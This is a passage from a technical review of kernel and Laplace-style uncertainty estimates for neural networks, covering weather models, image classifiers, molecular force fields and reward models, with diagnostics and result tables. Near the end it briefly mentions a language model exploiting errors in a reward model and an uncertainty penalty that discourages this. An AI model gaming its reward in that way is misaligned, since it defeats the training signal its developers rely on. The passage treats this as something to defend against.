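The most direct evidence that the variance is informative is its Spearman correlation with absolute error, which the study reports for temperature at the 850-hectopascal level.

| Model | 6 h | 12 h | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Aurora | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
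| FourCastNetV2 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| AIFS | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.32 |

Only four of the 24 values exceed 0.3, the study's threshold for an adequate result. The study's text reports a range of 0.25 to 0.33 for AIFS across lead times, but the AIFS values in its table go as low as 0.08. By comparison, Ananth and Yue's gradient-based variance had an average correlation of 0.68 with force errors in small molecules.

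All 18 values for Aurora, FourCastNetV2 and AIFS are positive, which suggests a weak but real relationship. However, the values are not independent, because each model's six come from the same dates. With 100 independent dates, chance alone would move a correlation by about 0.1 in either direction. The study also chose the rank with the highest correlation, which raises the values. For FourCastNetV2, the selected ranks were 3 to 20, where most of the score is still the distance from the average features. The result may therefore reflect that distance more than the kernel correction.

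The claim that the method needs little computation is better supported. Once the features are available, a new forecast needs one multiplication by a matrix of at most 1,536 by 50 numbers, and the stored matrices take up about 50 megabytes per model. Preparation is slower. It handles about seven dates per hour for FourCastNetV2 on one L4 graphics processor, so running 100 routine dates as controls would take a little over 14 hours.

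## How can a collapse be detected and prevented?

To detect a collapse, we need to compare the variances at familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The weather study lacked routine dates for this comparison. With both kinds of input, a single eigendecomposition is usually enough to tell whether the variance needs rescaling, a different formula or different features.

### A diagnostic procedure

The test needs known inputs to determine the eigenvalues, held-out familiar inputs, and several sets of unfamiliar inputs. The familiar inputs must be held out because, with the full gradient and low noise, the variance is close to zero on the training data and larger at almost every new input. Comparing training inputs with unfamiliar ones could therefore give an AUROC near 1 even if the variance couldn't separate new familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

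Useful unfamiliar inputs for testing include a class or season left out of training, familiar inputs with added blur or reduced contrast, and inputs from an unrelated dataset. Reduced contrast is a good test for short feature vectors. Each set needs separate results, because an average can hide a reversed ranking in one of them.

1. Compute the eigenvalues λ_j of ΦᵀΦ, and record the components c_j and the prior variance of every test input.
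2. Compute the correction-only variance for every k and for values of s² from well below the smallest nonzero eigenvalue to well above the largest. Don't add the noise variance to the result.
3. For each set, plot the level, contrast and AUROC against k and against s². The level is the median share of the prior variance that remains. The contrast is the median variance of the unfamiliar inputs divided by that of the held-out familiar ones.
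4. Plot the same quantities for the prior variance alone and for the residual outside the top k directions alone.

With 512 features, 10,000 test inputs and 20 values of s², computing the results for every k takes about 100 million multiplications when using running sums over the directions.

Setting k = 0 in the full formula gives the prior variance, which is the squared feature length. If the full formula ranks inputs no better than the prior variance does, the correction adds nothing to the ranking. Letting s² go to zero gives the residual. If the residual ranks inputs as well as the full formula does, the ranking depends on whether an input has a component outside the kept directions, not on how the formula weights those directions.

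Small differences in AUROC may be due to chance. If the variance is uninformative, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04 with 100 inputs of each type and 0.013 with 1,000. Picking the best of many settings also inflates the score, so the final evaluation should use new inputs, including at least one kind of unfamiliar input that wasn't used to pick the settings.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Remedy |
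|---|---|---|
| Low level everywhere, but high contrast and AUROC | Low noise or many known inputs | Multiply the variance by a constant |
| High contrast until we add the noise variance | Noise much larger than the epistemic part | Rank inputs by the epistemic part alone |
| AUROC below 0.5 with the whole kernel truncated, but high with the correction-only formula | Missing residual | Keep the full prior variance |
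| AUROC no better than for feature length, and level near 1 | k too small or s² too large | Increase k or reduce s² |
| AUROC below 0.5 at k = 0, with short unfamiliar feature vectors | Differences in feature length | Centre or normalise the features, or use a stationary kernel |
| AUROC falls as s² decreases | Irrelevant variation in the flat directions | Increase s², then test on other unfamiliar inputs |
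| AUROC near 0.5 at every setting, but a classifier trained on the features separates the sets | Unsuitable formula, for example after neural collapse | Try the distance to the nearest class mean |
| AUROC near 0.5 at every setting, and the classifier fails too | Features have probably lost the difference | Use gradients from earlier layers or another network |
| Negative variances, or results that depend on numerical precision | Subtraction of nearly equal numbers | Use the Cholesky or spectral form |

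The classifier in two of these rows is only for diagnosis. It should be nonlinear, and we should test it on held-out inputs. If the features no longer capture the difference, another option is to train a new network with a sensitivity constraint.

### How to set the noise

The noise variance s² has two roles. It determines how much weight the flat directions receive inside the formula, and it is added to the result to account for random variation in the outcomes. An exact GP uses the same value for both, but setting them separately often helps because a network's errors also have causes that the GP leaves out.

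Ananth and Yue choose the inner value on validation data. They then fit the total variance as σ² = av + b², where v is the kernel variance, by minimising

Σ_i [e_i²/σ_i² + log σ_i²]

over held-out errors e_i. This maximises the Gaussian likelihood of the errors. The first term penalises error bars that are too short, and the second penalises ones that are too long. The factor a converts the kernel's arbitrary units into those of the outcome, and b² is the part of the error that doesn't vary with v.

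For example, suppose half the held-out inputs have a kernel variance of 0.1 and a mean squared error of 1.2, while the other half have 0.5 and 2.0. The best fit is a = 2 and b² = 1. An unfamiliar input with a kernel variance of 5 then gets a total variance of 11. Ananth and Yue fit a and b on one half of the data, apply them to the other half, and then swap, to avoid testing on the data used for fitting.

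The same likelihood can help choose the inner s² if the fit is repeated for each candidate value. But familiar inputs vary little in the flat directions, so their errors provide little evidence about how to weight those directions. Leaving out one region or class at a time is a more relevant test.

#### Marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood needs no separate validation set. For a prior variance of 1, its negative logarithm is

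½ Σ_i [r_i²/(λ_i + s²) + log(λ_i + s²)]

plus a constant. The sum runs over the eigenvectors of the n × n matrix ΦΦᵀ, and r_i is the component of the network's errors along the ith one. The first term favours a noise variance large enough to explain the errors, and the second favours a small one.

When a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the errors are near zero, so only the second term remains and the best s² is close to zero. Wilson and colleagues observed the first term vanish during training, while the second barely changed. The marginal likelihood is therefore more informative on a calibration set that the network was not trained on, because the errors there are real prediction errors.

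#### Why the discarded eigenvalues are a poor guide

Setting s² to the mean of the discarded eigenvalues, as in the weather study, is especially unreliable with few samples. For example, with 100 centred inputs and 95 directions kept, the estimate depends on at most four nonzero eigenvalues.

A more basic problem is that a number computed from the features alone can serve at most as the s² inside the formula, not as the noise added to the result. Multiplying all the last-layer activations by 10 and dividing the output weights by 10 leaves every prediction the same but makes every eigenvalue 100 times as large. If the prior variance stays at 1, the s² inside the formula should also grow by a factor of 100. The noise added to the result should stay the same, because the measurements haven't changed.

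### How to set the rank

For the last layer, we can usually keep every direction. If we use the full gradient and have to drop some, we should first choose s², then keep the full prior variance and increase the number of directions kept, k, until the next eigenvalue is below s²/10. This keeps the error under 10%.

If the eigenvalues are 99, 9 and 0.99, this rule keeps two directions when s² = 10 and all three when s² = 1. Capping the correction ratio, for example at the 0.9 proposed in the weather study, does not provide the same guarantee.

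### LinearSampling and early stopping

Wilson and colleagues avoid the eigendecomposition by training copies of the linearised model. Their software, LinearSampling, adds a random Gaussian change to the trained weights, then uses gradient descent to fit the linearised model to its targets on the training data. These targets are the observed outcomes in regression and the trained network's own outputs in classification. Repeating this with different random changes gives a set of models, and the variance of their predictions estimates the kernel variance.

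Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that affect the training outputs. The random changes in all other directions remain, so after full convergence the variance equals the zero-noise limit of the kernel variance. With 512 last-layer features and 50,000 training inputs, that limit could easily be zero everywhere, in which case all the copies would make the same predictions.

In practice, the copies still differ because training stops early. For squared error with a factor of ½, each step of size h multiplies the random change along direction j by 1 − hλ_j. After t steps, a fraction (1 − hλ_j)^(2t) of its prior variance remains. The table gives this fraction for the sheet-like cloud with h = 0.01.

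| Eigenvalue | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| 38 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.13 | < 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.30 | < 0.0001 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.0003 |

After 10 steps, the result is close to truncating the correction at k = 2. This is the safer kind of truncation because the slow directions keep their prior variance. After 1,000 steps, the variance is almost zero in every direction. The number of steps therefore has a similar role to k and belongs on the diagnostic plots.

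Numerical precision also affects how many directions are lost to rounding. Wilson and colleagues found that most of the last-layer singular values they measured, as fractions of the largest, were between the rounding limits of 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. They suggest that losing directions this way might even improve the variance, but leave the question to future work.

The table below gives some of their results for ResNet-50 image classifiers. The AUROC compares unfamiliar images with correctly classified familiar ones.

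| Familiar and unfamiliar images | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, all layers | Time, last layer | Time, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 34 s | 7 min 36 s |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 0.838 | 0.792 | 33 s | 7 min 23 s |
| ImageNet and plants | 0.773 | 0.796 | 10 h 44 min | 21 h 58 min |

A deep ensemble scored 0.909 and 0.797 in the first two comparisons and took about 47 hours for each. LinearSampling is much faster, but the ImageNet times show that even the last layer can require substantial computation.

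Leaving out misclassified familiar images makes the task easier than separating all familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The score is the variance of the predicted class's probability, not of its logit, so an unfamiliar input with a confident prediction can score low even if its logit is very uncertain. For example, with two classes and a logit variance of 1, a first-order approximation gives a probability variance of about 0.06 at a probability of 0.5, but only 0.0001 at 0.99.

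As with an ensemble, using few copies also makes the variance estimate noisy, which can make it hard to reliably rank inputs with similar variances.

### Alternating projections

*Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024) uses projection to sample weight changes that leave all the linearised model's training predictions unchanged. For a network that fits its data perfectly, LinearSampling approaches the same distribution by gradient descent.

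To preserve a prediction, a weight change must be at right angles to that prediction's gradient. Enforcing this for all the training data at once requires inverting a matrix with one row for every output of every example. Alternating projections avoid this by splitting the data into batches. The algorithm removes the part of a random weight change that affects predictions on the first batch, then the part that affects predictions on the second, and so on. Each correction can disturb an earlier one, so the algorithm goes through the batches repeatedly.

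Suppose the two training gradients point along (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), each in its own batch, and the random change is (1, 1, 1). Removing the component along the first gradient gives (0, 1, 1), and then removing the component along the second gives (−0.5, 0.5, 1). A second pass gives (−0.25, 0.25, 1). The unwanted part halves with each pass, and the result approaches (0, 0, 1), which affects neither prediction.

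Convergence is slower if the gradients are nearly parallel. After 100 passes, about 5% of the unwanted part remains if the angle between them is 10 degrees, and about 97% remains if it is 1 degree. The remainder lies along the direction in which the two gradients barely differ, which has a small eigenvalue. Stopping early therefore acts like truncating the correction, as it does in LinearSampling.

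Miani and colleagues prove that the variance is zero at every training input and positive at any test input whose gradient lies outside the span of the training gradients. They conclude that unfamiliar data are guaranteed to have higher variance than training data. But new inputs that resemble the training data usually have gradients outside the span too, so the guarantee doesn't distinguish them from unfamiliar inputs.

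They also derive the best prior variance in closed form from the marginal likelihood. It is the squared length of the trained weight vector divided by the number of directions that the training gradients span. (The paper prints this ratio as the prior precision, but its definitions imply that it is the variance.) The prior variance sets the scale of the variance and doesn't affect the ranking.

Each pass used to draw a sample takes about as much computation as one training epoch, so thirty samples with ten passes each would take about as much as 300 epochs. Memory grows only linearly with the number of parameters, and Miani and colleagues applied the method to vision transformers with 28 million parameters.

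For a very large dataset, there may be no weight changes left to sample. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, which gives 1.28 billion gradients, far more than 28 million parameters. A version that needs less computation preserves only the loss on each image, so it has one constraint per image, but it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.4% to 85.5%. The original version left accuracy unchanged but also didn't improve the likelihood of the correct classes.

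#### Results on unfamiliar images

A companion method, Sketched Lanczos, computes the variance without sampling. It estimates the leading eigendirections and subtracts their contribution from the squared gradient length, so it does have an explicit cut. But it compresses the eigenvectors with a random projection, so it can keep more of them in the same amount of memory.

The table gives AUROCs for small networks when each method could store only three vectors the length of the weight vector. A method that stores full eigenvectors can therefore keep at most three. The diagonal method ignores interactions between weights.

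| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Sketched Lanczos | Low-rank Laplace | Diagonal Laplace | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and clothing | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Digits and Japanese characters | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Clothing and digits | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

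Sketched Lanczos did best in the third and fourth rows, but it generally assigned lower uncertainty to clothing than to the digits the network was trained on. The low-rank method did the same, so compression is unlikely to be the cause. The AUROC of the gradient length alone would show whether the prior variance already produced this reversed ranking.

Sketched Lanczos was tested on ImageNet with a transformer of about 200 million parameters, using several classes left out of training as unfamiliar images. Its AUROC was 0.83 for volcanoes but 0.37 for odometers, which means that odometers usually received lower uncertainty than familiar images. An average over the classes would have hidden this failure.

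### Random projections and active learning

AdaptNTK computes its variance without an eigenvalue cut or repeated training. Ananth and Yue tested it on a 724,240-parameter network that predicts molecular energies and forces. A random projection reduced each gradient of the predicted energy to 512 features for the weight-space formula.

The random projection mixes all the original directions, so even components outside the span of the training gradients overlap slightly with the projected training data. On average, such a component keeps about 1 − m/p of its variance, where p is the number of projected features and m is the sum of λ_j/(λ_j + s²) over the projected eigenvalues. With m = 50 and p = 512, it keeps about 90%. If s² is so small that m approaches p, the variance disappears. The projection therefore needs several times as many features as there are well-determined directions.

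Ananth and Yue trained on 1,000 configurations of each of four molecules and tested on 2,000 others. They compared the kernel variance with four alternatives. One was an ensemble of three networks. SWAG drew weights from a Gaussian fitted to snapshots from late in training. Monte Carlo dropout repeated each prediction 20 times with random units switched off, and the evidential method trained an extra output to predict uncertainty.

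The retention score tracks the error of the remaining configurations as others are removed in order of decreasing uncertainty. A score of 0 is ideal, and 1 is no better than random removal. Calibration error is the average relative gap between predicted and actual error sizes after rescaling.

| Method | Spearman correlation | Retention score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel variance | 0.683 | 0.312 | 0.0125 |
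| Ensemble | 0.642 | 0.310 | 0.0153 |
| SWAG | 0.463 | 0.547 | 0.0476 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.348 | 0.633 | 0.0105 |
| Evidential | 0.302 | 0.735 | 0.0238 |

The kernel variance matched the ensemble while using only one network. Dropout had the lowest calibration error but ranked errors poorly, which confirms that good calibration does not guarantee good ranking.

The main application is active learning, in which the variance determines which configurations to label next. Ananth and Yue started with 50 labelled configurations and added 50 at a time. On Transition-1X, a dataset of chemical reactions, AdaptNTK reached a force error of about 4 kcal/mol/Å with roughly 450 labels, while the ensemble needed close to 1,000. At 1,000 labels, AdaptNTK's error was about 1, compared with 4 for the ensemble and 6 to 11 for the other methods.

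Much of this gain came from updating the variance after each selection. Without the updates, the final error was about 3 instead of 1.2. The final error stayed between 1.22 and 1.34 as the number of projected features varied from 128 to 2,048, and using more features did not reduce it.

A timing run on Transition-1X took 2,423 seconds, compared with 6,225 for the ensemble. Most of the saving came from training one network instead of three.

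These experiments don't directly test whether the variance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The four-molecule test used configurations from the same simulations as the training data. The gains on Transition-1X extended to configurations near the transition states of reactions, which suggests that AdaptNTK selected informative examples, but Ananth and Yue report no AUROC for recognising those configurations. They also didn't compare AdaptNTK with methods designed to select diverse configurations, and they tested only gas-phase molecules.

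### Language models and reward models

Wilson and colleagues applied LinearSampling to the 124-million-parameter language model GPT-2 after training it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The AUROC for separating correctly classified reviews from misclassified ones was 0.823 using only the last layer and 0.842 using all layers, but this difference was within the variation between runs. Using only the last layer took 0.26 hours and 21 gigabytes, while using all layers took 2.55 hours and 71 gigabytes. All the reviews came from the familiar dataset, so this tested the detection of errors rather than of unfamiliar text.

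A reward model scores a language model's responses by human preferences, and developers use these scores to train the language model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the Laplace approximation to a reward model's output layer, which has about 512 parameters, and keeps the language model beneath that layer fixed. The resulting variance helps choose which pairs of responses to show to people. As in AdaptNTK, the purpose is to collect informative labels, which doesn't require a sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

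Preference data also affect which variance we should compute. People compare two responses to the same prompt, so the data constrain only the difference between their rewards. If the responses have features (5, 1) and (5, 2), the difference is (0, 1), and the comparison provides no information about the first direction. That direction adds 25 to the variance of each reward but nothing to the variance of their difference. Using the variance of a single reward could make a response look unfamiliar because of features it shares with every other response to the prompt.

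Another approach is to learn the uncertainty during training. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains a model to predict a distribution of rewards for each response and measures uncertainty from the overlap between these distributions. The paper reports that its method recognises unfamiliar samples better than existing uncertain reward models. The method then penalises uncertain rewards to discourage the language model from exploiting errors in the reward model. Unlike a last-layer variance, it requires training a new reward model.
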